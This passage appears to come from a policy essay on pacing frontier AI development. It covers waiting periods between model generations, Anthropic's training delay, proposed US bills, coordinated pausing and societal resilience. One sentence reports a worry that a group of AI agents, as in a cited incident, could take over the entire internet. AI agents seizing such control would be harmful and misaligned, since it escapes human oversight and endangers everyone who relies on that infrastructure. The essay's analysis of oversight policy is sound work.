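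Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises the details. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed third parties could block training as well as release. Capability thresholds would also stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safety and security hadn't kept up with its capabilities. These rules would apply before public release, when the warnings about Astra and Mythos Preview were most useful.

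The law would also make a company wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and it can still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview by nine weeks. If each generation took nine weeks and couldn't start until researchers could use the previous one, a 14-day wait for access would make the cycle 22% longer. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make it roughly two to two and a half times as long. The true effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers can keep using the older model during the wait.

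Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme capability, so the waits would total 84 days. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wants it to stop. The fog is a reasonable comparison if the time horizons are as uncertain as ErnestScribbler found. But even a short wait has some value, because it gives testers two weeks with a finished model before it starts work on its successor, far longer than the 24 hours Anthropic allowed for Mythos Preview.

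Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks at the current doubling time. During the delay, the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that the delay was useful.

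The bills before the US Congress would intervene at different points. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Approval before release would have given a regulator a say over Mythos Preview's public launch, but a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the six weeks of internal use. A limit on growth could take effect earlier, but it would require a way to measure growth, and a company could stay within a limit on average ability while one dangerous skill jumped.

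Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage. At the current rate, time horizon would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. If he is right, a law passed in January 2027 would take effect about a year too late. In another essay, Amodei wrote that early policy action was at least a year behind AI's progress.

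### Who would stop, and what if nobody does

Competition is the main obstacle to acting on a warning. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An older paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, suggests ways around this. In one, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies agree to pause if any model fails. Companies that agree to hold back a product together risk breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's help.

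Companies would also need to check on one another. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic made a pause conditional on a credible way to show companies had in fact slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted Anthropic's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The later delays are some evidence against his view, though Anthropic chose how long they lasted.

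Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei's proposals include outside evaluators and a binding law, but until such a law exists, a warning goes first to people whose company loses money by acting on it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and at OpenAI management makes the final decision. A company could meet every testing deadline in its policy and still release the model despite a warning.

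Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would rely less on controlling the pace of capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience to exploits would include repairing software faster and recovering quickly from successful attacks. This work helps even when nobody foresees a jump in capability, or when the company that foresees it says nothing. Defenders still need lead time, because a hospital that takes three months to install a repair is open to attack for those three months.
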